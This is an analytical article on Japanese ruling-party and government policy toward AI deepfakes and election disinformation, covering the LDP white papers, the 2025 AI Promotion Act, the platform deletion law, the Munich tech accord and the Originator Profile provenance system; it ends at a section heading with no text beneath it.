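# Takuya Hirai and the LDP's AI team on deepfakes, disinformation and elections

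## Hirai, the party's AI team and their approach to regulation

Takuya Hirai, a politician in Japan's main governing party, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), was the country's first digital minister. He has headed the LDP's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (the digital headquarters), where the party develops its technology policy. Its Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI team) published white papers on AI in April 2023 and April 2024. Both are mainly about getting Japan to build and use more AI, but they also cover AI-generated false information and the risk of interference in democratic politics.

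Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive people, whereas misinformation is spread without that intent. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to pass for a real one. The same deepfake can be both disinformation and misinformation, as when someone spreads a fake video of a candidate to deceive voters and a voter who believes it forwards it. The AI team and the Japanese government use one term for both, 偽・誤情報, roughly "fake and mistaken information". The combined term works as a chapter heading but less well in a law, because guilt often depends on intent.

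### Hirai's posts and his own words

Hirai came to technology policy from advertising and broadcasting. His official career record, *HIRAI Takuya* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan), begins in April 1980, when he joined the advertising company Dentsu. In November 1987, aged 29, he became chief executive of Nishinippon Broadcasting, which his family owns. He won a seat in the House of Representatives, the lower chamber of Japan's parliament (the Diet), as an independent in June 2000 and joined the LDP that December.

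The LDP mostly gave Hirai jobs in publicity and IT. In September 2009, just after the party lost power, he took over its Publicity and Strategies Division and its special committee on IT strategy. A year later he became director of its Internet Media Division. He was acting chair of the public relations headquarters from September 2015 and chair from August 2017.

In October 2018 Hirai entered the cabinet as minister in charge of IT, science, space and intellectual property. By October 2019 he was back at the party, chairing its Digital Nation Special Committee. Yoshihide Suga made him minister for digital transformation in 2020. Hirai became the Digital Agency's first minister when it opened on 1 September 2021, and left on 4 October, when Suga's government ended.

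His later party posts are harder to date. The events company TEAMZ, in its speaker profile *平井 卓也* (his name in Japanese), lists him as head of both public relations and the digital headquarters. The profile mentions nine election wins, so it was written after the October 2024 election. But it predates the change of party leadership in October 2025, so it does not show which of the two posts he holds today. He still sits in the House of Representatives.

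Holding both posts made Hirai responsible for how the LDP presents itself to voters and for the rules it proposes for digital technology. He has said little in public about deepfakes or platforms (services such as social networks that distribute what other people post). The clearest evidence of his thinking on online politics is a set of slides he presented on 21 December 2012, five days after the LDP won back power, titled *ＩＣＴ戦略における電子行政の重要性* ("The importance of e-government in ICT strategy"). The business federation Keidanren hosts the slides. Their list of information technology policies includes, near the end, lifting the ban on online election campaigning.

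Until the Diet changed the law in 2013, candidates could not update their websites or post on social networks during the official campaign period. Hirai's list put this change alongside cybersecurity, disaster response and a convenient personal ID number, as part of digital modernisation. The list, which predates the word "deepfake" by five years, shows that he wanted campaigning to move online but not what he would do about false posts.

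### From a party paper to government policy

The AI team was launched in January 2023 under Masaaki Taira, another LDP member of the lower house, according to *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law"* (2024) by the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai. Taira had taken charge of a digital headquarters team on NFTs (tradable digital tokens) in January 2022 and released a white paper on them that March, according to his TEAMZ speaker profile, *masaaki taira*. The AI team worked at a similar pace, releasing its first paper about three months after its launch. Taira's team wrote that paper, although Hirai headed the parent body.

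A party white paper is not binding, but it matters if ministers take it up. In the LDP, a team usually drafts the paper, the digital headquarters discusses it, and the party submits it to the government. The Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) records that the headquarters submitted its proposal on 20 May 2025 to Taira, who had joined the cabinet as a minister the previous October. He returned to party work under Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025. The crypto exchange bitbank reported in *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に* ("Taira stays in charge of AI and Web3 under the Takaichi cabinet") that he became acting head of the digital headquarters and chair of its AI/web3 Subcommittee.

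The party was using the same route in April 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years* described a party proposal that was to go to the digital headquarters the next day and then feed into the government's AI Basic Plan, due for revision that summer.

The subtitle of the LDP's second white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) ("AI White Paper 2024: New Strategies in Stage II"), calls for Japan to become the world's most AI-friendly country. The communications ministry put the paper on its website as reference material. The phrase later appeared in the title of the opening chapter of Japan's Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan* (2026), the English version of the first national plan, and the revised plan that Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) issued in July repeated it. The party's ideas about binding rules met much more difficulty than this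 slogan, which was easy to adopt.

### Guidelines first

In 2023 the AI team had not settled how much to rely on soft law, meaning guidelines that companies follow voluntarily, and how much on hard law, meaning obligations that the state can enforce. The Liberal Democratic Party's *The AI White Paper* (2023) warned of "highly sophisticated fake information" and noted that Japan had no hard law focused on AI while other countries were considering it. The team picked out three areas where the government should examine whether legislation was necessary: serious violations of human rights, national security, and interference with the democratic process, including elections.

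A year later, the AI team's 2024 white paper put voluntary guidelines first and reserved hard law, in the "minimum necessary" amount, for AI that poses an extremely high risk. Most of the argument for this approach is economic. One chapter covers competitiveness (wider use of AI, research, infrastructure) and another covers safety. The safety chapter makes separate recommendations on governance and on false information made with generative AI. The "extremely high risk" test therefore belongs to the governance discussion and does not by itself determine what should happen to a fake video of a candidate.

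The government was moving in the same direction. Its AI Guidelines for Business, a single voluntary framework for companies, came out in the same month as the white paper. In a May 2024 paper on AI law, Japan's Cabinet Office argued that suitable guardrails help innovation and that the two are not opposites. That paper, too, covered AI-generated false information separately from high-risk developers and from AI that people are likely to misuse.

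There is a decent case for starting with guidelines, because the technology changes faster than legislatures can pass laws, and most of the harm people do with AI is already illegal when they do it by other means. But guidelines for business leave an obvious gap on disinformation, because they influence companies that want to behave well, not someone who fakes a politician's voice the week before a vote.

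### The draft basic law of February 2024

Two months before the 2024 white paper, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"), by Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024), outlined a binding law called the "Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI". Four of the five experts who wrote it were lawyers, and the fifth, Naoto Ikegai, was a professor at Hitotsubashi University. They signed as volunteers from the AI team's working group, and Atsumi & Sakai called the text a private proposal, so it was never an LDP bill. However, Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* relayed a newspaper report that the party would ask the government for a law that year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. Disinformation was one of the stated reasons.

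The drafters mostly argued that Japan could be left without information about the most capable AI models. They wrote that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules for these models, while Japan relied on guidelines. They warned that a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process (the G7's 2023 framework for advanced AI) might offer its model in Japan while the Japanese government knew nothing about its training data or security. They also warned that a large American developer might have an accident and respond first to American and European regulators, who had legal powers over it, while the Japanese government waited for details.

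Their remedy started with designation. The state would name certain developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products, according to the models' scale and purpose. The drafters left open how to measure scale. Each designated developer would then have seven duties:

- test its AI for safety in especially risky areas, using both its own staff and outsiders;
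- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them;
- adopt a way of telling users when generative AI is in use;
- publish what its AI can and cannot do;
- promote research on the risks AI poses to society.

The law would state these duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute. The state could publish its assessment and ask for corrections, and after an incident or a breach it could demand information and inspect premises. The law would enforce these requirements with surcharges and criminal penalties, but the amounts were still to be decided.

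Only the duty to tell users about generative AI bears directly on deepfakes. The drafters took their list of duties from voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made in the United States, but they loosened this one. The American commitment was to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images through watermarks or provenance (information attached to a file that shows where it came from). The Japanese version would have required a system that notifies users, without specifying the technique. It would have applied only to the makers of the largest models, so people who posted deepfakes and platforms that spread them would have had no new obligations.

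The draft and the white paper are more alike than the draft's penalties and inspections suggest. The draft would apply to a handful of very large developers and let industry write the details, which is one reasonable reading of "minimum necessary".

### What the AI Promotion Act kept

Within a year the plan for such a law had been dropped. The fullest account is Hiroki Habuka's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Habuka notes that the February draft and the government's May paper had both recommended new rules for large foundation models. Then Donald Trump won the American election and repealed his predecessor's order on AI, and doubts grew in Europe about the burden of its own AI Act. In Japan, the LDP lost its majority in October 2024, which made any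 ambitious bill hard to pass. On 4 February 2025 a government study group recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures. It rejected rules that apply only to large models because it considered actual risk a better guide than size.

The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet soon afterwards, on 28 February 2025, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). The Diet passed it on 28 May, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The Cabinet Office's one-page outline, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要* ("Outline of the AI Act"), makes it easy to compare the Act with the draft.

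| | Draft basic law, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Designated developers of large foundation models | Businesses in general |
| What they must do | Seven specific duties | Cooperate with government measures |
| What the state can do | Demand reports, inspect premises, ask for corrections | Gather information, investigate cases that infringe people's rights, give guidance and advice |
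| Penalties | Surcharges and criminal penalties | None |

The Act kept the half of the draft on promoting AI and a weak version of its provisions on information. It also created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister, in line with the AI team's 2023 call for a "command tower" for AI policy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* classes the Act as a fundamental law, a Japanese type of statute that sets principles and direction and leaves detailed rules for private companies to other instruments.

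For deepfakes, the loss was smaller than the table suggests because the draft offered so little against them. Under the Act, the government can study cases in which AI has harmed someone's rights and advise the companies involved, but any punishment has to come from older laws. The study group thought these laws covered much of the problem, and CSIS reports that the group's list of existing laws already covers the manipulation of information through disinformation. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, had told the Diet that the coming legislation would let the government begin with guidance and take stronger measures if guidance failed, but the official outline includes guidance without any stronger measures.

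The AI Act includes a review clause, and the government has begun to look at the law again. On 22 October 2026 Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, opened a new council on AI and digital reform. He asked for a review of the AI Act and related laws in the name of "trustworthy AI" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* ["AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council"], 2026). By then people in the LDP were again calling for penalties, this time aimed at platforms. Kihara planned to address the spread of AI through the economy first, with an interim report due by the end of the year, and stronger AI governance after the new year.

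## What the 2024 white paper proposed on disinformation and elections

The AI team's main statement on deepfakes takes up about a page in chapter 3 of the Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 white paper, under the heading "Countermeasures against dis/misinformation using generative AI". It briefly describes the problem and then makes five recommendations. Only the first clearly involves binding duties, and the government had sent the Diet a bill to create them six weeks before the paper came out.

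### The problem as the team saw it

The team wrote that generative AI had made it easy to produce realistic street scenes and landscapes, and images and videos that closely resemble famous people. Such material was already spreading widely online, whether or not those sharing it meant to deceive. Developers were building safeguards into their models, but the team described a cat-and-mouse game with users who try to get round them. Its example of a safeguard was a model refusing to explain how to make guns or explosives. This kind of safeguard does little to prevent deepfakes, because a request for a picture of a politician at a podium contains nothing obviously illegal.

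The team gave two reasons for urgency. False reports are hard to control once they have spread, so corrections tend to come too late. False reports can also cost lives during a disaster or an accident.

Japan had just had such a disaster, although the team did not mention it. An earthquake struck the Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024, and the next day the prime minister appealed to people not to spread malicious falsehoods about the damage. According to an annex to a 2024 report by a communications ministry expert panel, *様々なステークホルダーによる課題への対応状況* ("How stakeholders are responding to the issues"), the ministry asked four large platforms on 2 January to deal with false posts under their own terms of use. Three days later it asked them for daily reports on deleted posts, suspended accounts and how they had handled claims that fact-checkers had found false.

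The white paper's diagnosis ends with elections. The team called them the foundation of democracy and noted that 2024 was a worldwide "election year" and that many countries were concerned about AI-based interference. It also acknowledged that false information harms elections whether or not AI produced it. But it cited no Japanese case and did not estimate how common deepfakes of candidates were.

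An appendix lists the team's 33 meetings between April 2023 and March 2024, two of which had disinformation on the agenda. On 7 June 2023 the team heard from Shinichi Yamaguchi, a researcher at the International University of Japan who studies false information online, and from the digital identity firm xID and the software maker Adobe. On 13 March 2024 it heard from Fujitsu's research arm and from Isao Echizen, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics. Google and Meta discussed their AI work at other meetings. Nobody at the two disinformation sessions ran elections or a social network, which may explain why the recommendations are more specific about technology than about campaigns.

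### The five recommendations

The team first asked the government to create rules requiring platforms to delete illegal, rights-infringing content faster, including impersonation videos made with generative AI, and to be open about how they handle it. The white paper does not specify which platforms the rules should cover, how fast they should act or what penalties they should face, but the bill already before the Diet dealt with all three.

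For false information more generally, the white paper proposed that the government consider "comprehensive measures", including institutional ones, settle them by around the summer of 2024 and then carry out whatever was necessary. The Japanese word translated as "institutional", *seido*, can refer to a statute, a subsidy scheme or an administrative procedure, so the proposal does not commit the government to a law. The Japanese text also tells the government to proceed "with careful consideration" (慎重な配慮を払いつつ). The English version and the Japanese summary of main proposals at the back of the paper both omit that phrase, so they read as firmer than the full text. The team did not say what needed care, but it most likely meant freedom of expression. The proposal is also broader than its heading suggests, as the Japanese sentence covers false information circulating online and gives AI-made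 material as one example.

The team wanted government and industry to develop and test tools that identify AI-generated images and video, on the principle of meeting technology with technology. The proposal called for research spending and voluntary effort, but it set no target for accuracy and did not require any platform to use the tools. It also did not cover technology that shows where content comes from, such as Japan's Originator Profile, although the diagnosis had mentioned work of that kind.

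The communications ministry had already put money for such tools into its supplementary budget for fiscal 2023. According to the panel's annex, the programme was meant for fact-checkers examining a suspicious video, platforms looking for posts that break their own rules, and readers who want to know who published something. It therefore funded digital signatures and watermarks as well as detection.

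The fourth recommendation was for government and private bodies to promote fact-checking and media literacy "from children to the elderly". This too was voluntary, and the team did not say who should pay the fact-checkers or how to tell whether the lessons worked. Here too the ministry already had a programme. It had published a literacy roadmap in June 2023 and a website with about 50 courses and teaching materials, and in 2024 it added a session on false information to the smartphone classes it funds for older people.

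Only the last recommendation is specifically about elections. In it, the team asked companies to do in Japan what 20 global firms had promised at Munich two months earlier. The Japanese text addresses this request only to 関係事業者, "businesses concerned". The English version says "concerned parties", which a reader might take to include political parties, candidates or election officials. The team did not ask the LDP or its rivals to refrain from using deepfakes. It also did not name the businesses, set a date or say who would check on them.

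### The Munich accord

The companies announced their agreement on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference. PBS reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) that they had agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections.

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers two kinds of AI-generated audio, video and images. One is convincing material that deceptively fakes or alters the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures. The other gives voters false information about when, where or how they can vote. The accord does not cover AI-written articles and posts, or fakes made with ordinary editing software. It also excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

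The signatories made eight commitments:

- develop technology that identifies AI-made content or certifies where content came from;
- assess their own models for election risks;
- try to detect deceptive election content on their platforms;
- try to deal with it appropriately, with regard for satire and political expression;
- share tools and good practice with one another;
- tell the public about their policies;
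- keep talking to civil society groups and academics;
- support public education.

The commitments are weakly worded throughout. Companies are "seeking to" detect and "seeking to appropriately address" deceptive content, and much of the detail describes what their work "may" or "could" include. No commitment requires a company to remove a particular deepfake. All of them ran only "through 2024", which covered Japan's lower-house election in October 2024 but no later one.

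This voluntary scheme probably appealed to the AI team because the team generally preferred to try guidelines before law. Some of the largest AI developers and platforms already had a written list of promises, and they could act on it before the next election without waiting for the Diet. The scheme also spared the government from deciding which political videos were deceptive, which would be awkward for ministers whose own party was standing for election.

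It is less clear what "the same in Japan" would have added, because the accord was not limited to particular countries and Google, Meta, TikTok and X had all signed it. The clearest gap was among Japanese companies. The Munich Security Conference's current list of 27 signatories does not include LY Corporation, which runs LINE and Yahoo! Japan, so a domestic version could have helped by bringing in such firms.

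The accord's record gives little reason to think promises alone would have been enough. In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reviewed the 27 companies' answers to a US senator, their updates for the accord's website and their replies to its own questions. Eighty-five percent responded to the senator, but fewer than half sent the website an update, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, their reports covered about two-thirds of the commitments. X assured the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures.

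These figures measure only what companies reported, so those that reported nothing may still have acted. Outsiders could not check, because the accord included no agreed measures of progress or independent audit. The Brennan Center also acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. Two months after the accord was signed, the AI team had asked Japanese businesses to copy the model, before anyone could have known how well it worked.

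### A law already on its way

Results came soonest on the first recommendation, though the AI team can take little credit for them. On 10 May 2024, a month after the white paper, the Diet passed the Information Distribution Platform Act, an amended and renamed version of a 2001 law on internet providers' liability.

The law grew out of a study group that began in October 2018, according to Mihoko Kimura and Takayuki Inukai (2024), communications ministry officials who wrote the drafters' commentary on it. Pressure to act grew after the wrestler and reality television star Hana Kimura killed herself in 2020 following a barrage of online abuse (Bangkok Post, *Japan enacts revised law for swift removal of defamatory online posts*). In 2022 the ministry found that platforms were not open enough about how they handled abuse. That fiscal year its advice centre received 5,745 inquiries about illegal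 and harmful content, and two-thirds of those seeking help wanted to know how to get a post deleted. A working group recommended legal duties in November 2023. The Japan Times (2024) reported in January that a bill was coming, and the cabinet approved it on 1 March.

The white paper endorsed a defamation bill that ministers had already submitted. The team linked the bill to AI by presenting it as a remedy for impersonation videos too.

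The Act's new duties apply only to large platforms that the communications minister designates. In its implementing rules of March 2025, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set the main threshold at an average of 10 million people posting each month. Deletion must also be technically possible on the service, and there must be a real risk of violations of people's rights. Foreign companies must appoint a representative in Japan. In April 2025 the ministry designated Google (for YouTube), LY Corporation, Meta, TikTok and X. In May it added four more companies, including the operators of Pinterest and the video site Niconico.

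A designated platform must publish a simple method for people to request the deletion of a post they say violates their rights. It must look into each request without delay, using specialist staff for difficult questions, and tell the person whether it will delete the post and, if not, why. The Act caps the time for an answer at 14 days, and the implementing rules set it at seven. A platform may take longer if it needs to consult the poster or a specialist, provided it explains this within the seven days. Kimura and Inukai write that the exception is meant to stop platforms from deleting posts without proper thought to meet the deadline.

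The disclosure duties are wider, since they cover any deletion or account suspension. A platform must publish its criteria, notify the people whose posts it removes and report on its actions once a year. Under the implementing rules, the report includes how many posts the platform removed using AI and how many of its moderators understand Japanese.

The minister can demand information and issue orders, and a company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to ¥100 million. According to Digital Watch's *Japan investigates X for non-compliance with the harmful content law*, officials were reviewing whether X broke the law by requiring people without an account to register before asking for a deletion.

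### Why the Act does not cover falsehood as such

The Act sets deadlines and fines but does not order platforms to delete anything. The drafters thought that letting the state judge which posts should go would threaten freedom of expression, so they left the decision to the companies and regulated the procedure around it. For the same reason, they exempted the platform's investigation of a complaint from the minister's power to demand reports and give orders.

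The procedure is also open only to people whose rights a post has violated. A deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe probably defames the candidate, who can ask for its removal and should normally get an answer within a week. But a fake announcement that a polling station has moved may violate nobody's rights, in which case no one can use the procedure. The Munich accord covered false voting information of this kind, at least when it came as AI-made audio or video. Under the Act, the platform can leave such a post up, and if it chooses to delete the post, only the disclosure duties apply.

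A week is slow even for the candidate, since the official campaign for the lower house lasts 12 days. The Act keeps a special rule for candidates from 2013, when Japan allowed online campaigning. But according to an industry guide, that rule concerns posts that damage a candidate's reputation, so it does not help with the polling-station hoax either. In 2026, the LDP returned to the issue of false posts about elections.

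Other laws fill part of the gap. The expert panel's annex cites a man who posted on Twitter after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake that a lion had escaped from the zoo. Police pursued him for obstructing the zoo's business. In a civil case, a court applied the law on reputation to a blog post falsely linking a candidate for the Tokyo assembly to drug use. Both laws protect particular victims and would not have applied to a lie alone.

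### The ministry's expert panel

The second recommendation called for comprehensive measures by summer to deal with the remaining problems. A communications ministry panel had been working on this since 2023, studying how to keep information circulating healthily online.

After the Noto earthquake, the panel questioned platforms about how they had handled false posts and worked with fact-checkers and news organisations. It concluded that their efforts in Japan were insufficient and that they were not open enough about them. This reflected badly on a policy that relied on companies to act voluntarily. However, the panel expected the new Act to help where a false post also violates someone's rights, including fake advertisements that impersonate well-known people.

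Work on legal measures moved more slowly. The draft report that the panel discussed on 27 June 2024 left out the part on "institutional responses", which the AI team had asked for by summer. The ministry published the panel's results on 10 September, close to the team's deadline.

Some signs suggest that the party and the government influenced each other. According to a ministry compilation of government strategies from July, the growth strategy that the cabinet adopted on 21 June promised comprehensive measures against false information "including institutional aspects" (制度面も含む). The white paper uses the same Japanese phrase, but either side could have taken it from the other, because communications ministry officials had spoken at eight of the AI team's 33 meetings. The experts also overlapped. The minutes of the June meeting list Yamaguchi, who had briefed the AI team a year earlier, and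 Naoto Ikegai, who wrote the draft basic law with four others. The white paper can plausibly have contributed at most a deadline and the governing party's support for work that the ministry had already begun.

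## Originator Profile and other ways to show where content comes from

Deletion rules do little about a false notice that a polling station has moved, but content provenance helps voters recognise the genuine notice. Japan's best-known provenance technology is Originator Profile (OP), which lets readers check which organisation published a web article or advertisement and whether anyone has altered it.

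### What the party's documents contain

The English version of the AI team's 2024 white paper says that developers are building and testing technology that shows the source and creator of content. It does not name Originator Profile or any other product.

On 21 May 2024, the Liberal Democratic Party's digital headquarters published a broader strategy, *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024) ("Digital Nippon 2024"). Its main text does not name OP either. Hirai signed the foreword, which promises "human-friendly" digitalisation and argues that Japan can turn its late start into an advantage, but does not mention false information. The main text mostly condenses the party teams' earlier proposals on false information, including the cybersecurity team's call for more capacity to deal with foreign disinformation.

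The main text comes closest to discussing provenance in a passage on "trust services", such as electronic signatures and timestamps, which help prove that data is genuine. The headquarters noted that Japan has separate rules for these services, whereas the European Union has a single framework, and asked the government to consider unifying them. The request concerned business data crossing borders, not news or election videos, but OP also depends on signatures.

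A paper by the party's web3 team, attached to the strategy, is more directly linked to OP. The team recommended digital certificates that anyone can verify online, and wanted Japan to study earlier projects such as those under Trusted Web, a government programme. One of those projects was an OP trial in online advertising. The party therefore supported the principle and, indirectly, a programme that had paid for OP, but this falls well short of endorsing OP itself.

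### How Originator Profile works

OP's developer is a research association of media, advertising and technology companies, the Originator Profile Collaborative Innovation Partnership (CIP). Its conference slides from November 2024, Originator Profile CIP's *Originator Profile 技術のご紹介* (2024) ("An introduction to Originator Profile technology"), describe a profile with three parts:

- a core profile, which contains the public key that other people's software uses to check the organisation's signatures;
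- a web media profile, with contact details and policy statements;
- annotations, which are certificates from third parties, for example that the organisation exists or belongs to an industry body.

At launch, the partnership was to issue the core and media profiles itself and verify that each organisation existed. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association would certify which newspapers were its members. The partnership suggested that a ministry might certify local governments.

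Anyone can issue an annotation about an organisation, and the organisation chooses which ones to include in its profile. People who use the profile decide whose annotations to accept. An advertiser could, for instance, deal only with sites that the newspaper association has certified. OP does not give organisations an overall score for trustworthiness.

To sign an article, the publisher selects parts of the page, such as the headline and body, and uses a private key to create a signature that matches only that exact content. The signature is included in the page's code. If someone changes the headline and reposts the article, the signature no longer matches the text and the check fails. An advertisement on the same page can have its own signature from a different organisation.

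Readers need a browser extension to see Originator Profile (OP) information. The developers demonstrated it on the Yomiuri newspaper's website at a conference of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. According to W3C's transcript of the session, *Originator Profile Overview and further discussions* (2025), nothing appears until the reader clicks the OP button. A panel then shows who runs the site and who published the article, with links to details such as editorial and privacy policies. The extension also highlights the signed parts of the page.

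The extension cannot show publisher details for a page that has no signature. In the demonstration the button was green on every site, signed or not. The developers were considering grey for unsigned pages and red for errors, but had not made the change because almost no pages used OP yet. They were also still discussing what to do about stolen keys, a serious problem for any signature scheme because a thief with a newspaper's private key could publish a fake that passes the check.

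### Who runs it and how far it has got

Development of Originator Profile began in 2021. By October 2024 the partnership's members included most of Japan's big newspapers, the public broadcaster NHK, Nippon Television, the advertising groups Dentsu and Hakuhodo DY, and LY Corporation, according to slides by Originator Profile CIP. Google, Meta, TikTok and X were not on the list. Jun Murai, a W3C board member, chaired the partnership, and Keio University supervised the work.

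The publishers had both civic and commercial motives. In *Originator Profile cross industry project aims for safer cyberspace*, WAN-IFRA (2023), the world association of news publishers, quoted the Yomiuri's managing editor, Riichiro Maeki, as saying that newspapers must present themselves as "reliable, authentic sources". Originator Profile CIP's *Trusted web advertising system with OP* argued that buyers of online advertising could not automatically tell good publishers from bad ones, so income was moving to the bad ones.

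The state paid for some of the testing. The Digital Agency commissioned the advertising trial in fiscal 2023, and the communications ministry commissioned another the next year on false information in disaster areas. The second trial followed the Noto earthquake. After the earthquake, the partnership's members had planned to use OP on their own websites, working with local governments in the region, media companies covering the earthquake and telecoms firms. The ministry funded further development in fiscal 2025. OP's developers told the W3C session that they worked independently of the government. That may be true of the design, but the government funded some of the work.

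The partnership also drew up a charter to define OP's role. It was in circulation by August 2024, when Ambur (2024) announced a machine-readable version of its elements on a W3C mailing list. Later that year the partnership was considering having an outside body check whether people were using OP properly. Such a body would matter more than a statement of good intentions, because the partnership's members are among the organisations that benefit from a verified label.

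Adoption has run well behind schedule. Tatsuya Kurosaka, the partnership's secretary-general, wrote in a supplement to The Japan Times (2024), which is a member of the partnership, that some publishers planned to use OP routinely by the end of 2024. By November 2024 the target had slipped to early 2025 for a few media companies, with news aggregators, advertising and local governments to follow later that year. In November 2025 the Yomiuri and the Asahi, Japan's two largest newspapers, were still building OP into their publishing systems as part of a trial. Tottori prefecture was preparing to use it for public announcements after testing it the year before.

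Work sped up in 2026. In March the partnership reported to the communications ministry that it had finished the registry and signing server that media companies and local governments need, and a basic system for distributing signed advertisements (Originator Profile CIP's *「Originator Profile」の開発と社会実装* (2026), "Development and practical use of Originator Profile"). By August both newspapers had OP in their publishing systems, and developer tools had reached the Chrome and Firefox extension stores, according to PPC Land's *Yomiuri and Asahi gain cryptographic IDs as fake clones of their sites* (2026). These steps are all on the publishers' side, but OP's effect on disinformation depends on how many readers install the extension and click the button.

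### Content credentials, watermarks and detection

The main international alternative is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It attaches a signed record to a media file, and this record can include how the file was made. In one C2PA example, the record identifies a video generated from a text prompt as AI-generated.

News organisations can use the same standard to sign their own pictures and video. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers, whose certificates let viewers check who signed a file. OP's developers told W3C that their system differs because it can sign passages of text and builds a network of organisations that vouch for one another. Signing text is a clear difference, but the network looks like a smaller one, because IPTC also vouches for the publishers on its list.

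Watermarks and detection software are used to identify AI-generated content rather than to check for a publisher's signature. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system puts into its output. Detection software searches for traces that AI tends to leave by accident, so it can work without help from the person who made the fake. The white paper's call for tools to identify AI-generated images and video mainly concerned this kind of technology.

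| Technique | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Originator Profile | A particular organisation signed this content and nobody has changed it since | The content may be genuine but unsigned |
| C2PA | Who signed the file, and what they recorded about its origin and editing | Someone may have removed the record or never added one |
| Watermark | A particular AI system probably produced the content | Another system may have produced it, or editing may have destroyed the mark |
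| Detection software | The content probably came from AI | The software may have missed a fake from a newer model |

None of the four can establish that a statement is true, because a politician can lie in an authentic video. Campaigns can also use AI to make accurate videos.

### The fake Kishida video

In 2023 a fake video of Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, circulated online with Nippon Television's logo on it. The logo implied that the clip came from the broadcaster, and Originator Profile is designed to check that kind of claim.

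The partnership's 2024 slides include a similar, invented case in which someone posts a false report of a million new coronavirus infections in Tokyo and attributes it to a news organisation. The poster cannot produce that organisation's signature, so the report appears without one. According to a note on the slide, this requires the cooperation of X and other social networks.

If Nippon Television had signed all its clips and every platform had displayed the signatures, viewers would have seen the broadcaster's logo on the Kishida video but no signature, which is a good reason for suspicion. The missing signature would not have proved that the clip was fake, because a real broadcast that someone had filmed off a television screen would also have lacked one. It also would not have told viewers who made the clip or whether Kishida had ever said those words.

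On a platform that does not display signatures, viewers don't get even this clue, because the fake and a properly signed clip look the same in the feed. To check the clip, a viewer has to leave the platform and look for it on Nippon Television's own site. OP could then confirm that the site was genuine and that any denial there came from the broadcaster. This would help a journalist or a careful voter, but most people who see a short video while scrolling won't go to the trouble.

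C2PA suits video files better than OP does, but it has the same problem with display. Detection software has one advantage here, because a platform could run it on the fake without anything from Nippon Television. The platform would then have to decide what to do when the result was probably, but not certainly, right.

### Objections

OP can confirm the source of an article even when the article is wrong. Its supporters reply that it was never meant to check facts, and Kurosaka compared it to a product label that lists the manufacturer and ingredients. This is a good answer if they stick to it, but Kurosaka also wrote that verifying authenticity can often confirm the quality of information, and the partnership's slides describe OP as a way to separate trustworthy publishers from the rest. Both claims go much further than confirming a source. Kurosaka is probably right that most people who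 publish disinformation prefer to hide, but candidates and commentators also make false claims under their own names, and a signature might make those claims more persuasive.

While seeking international support, the partnership faced the question of whether OP was meant to decide what is true, which would be a "dystopia". The design offers some protection against this, since anyone can issue annotations and users choose which to accept. The partnership also said it did not intend to remain the issuing authority permanently. In May 2026 it was still planning the move to several issuers, according to W3C's *MINUTES CCG Asia-Pacific 2026-05-21* (2026). Until then, an association of large media and advertising companies has a good deal of control over who gets a profile.

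Small publishers, such as local news sites and freelance journalists, may have no profile because of the cost or effort, and readers who get used to seeing signatures may start to distrust anything without one. The choice between a grey and a red button therefore matters, because grey would suggest that nobody has checked the page, while red would suggest that something is wrong with it.

The advertising plans are a greater worry. In the partnership's model, a "malicious" site has no OP identifier, so the sale of advertising space fails and the site earns nothing. An honest site without an identifier would lose the sale too. The law doesn't require publishers to use OP, but they would have less choice in practice if large advertisers began to insist on it.

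The most damaging objection is that little of this works without support from browsers and platforms. The partnership accepts this and wants browsers such as Chrome and Safari to include OP as standard. It hoped to start promoting that in April 2025, but in November it was still asking W3C to take up the technology, and in May 2026 it was still discussing how to get OP into browsers and phones. At the 2025 session, a participant from the mobile operator NTT Docomo warned that users pay little attention to phishing, even though they are the ones at risk. One suggestion was for websites to show a small icon on the content itself, as some do with C2PA. Users would then need an extension only on sites that didn't cooperate, which could include social networks.

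### Why it suits a light-touch policy

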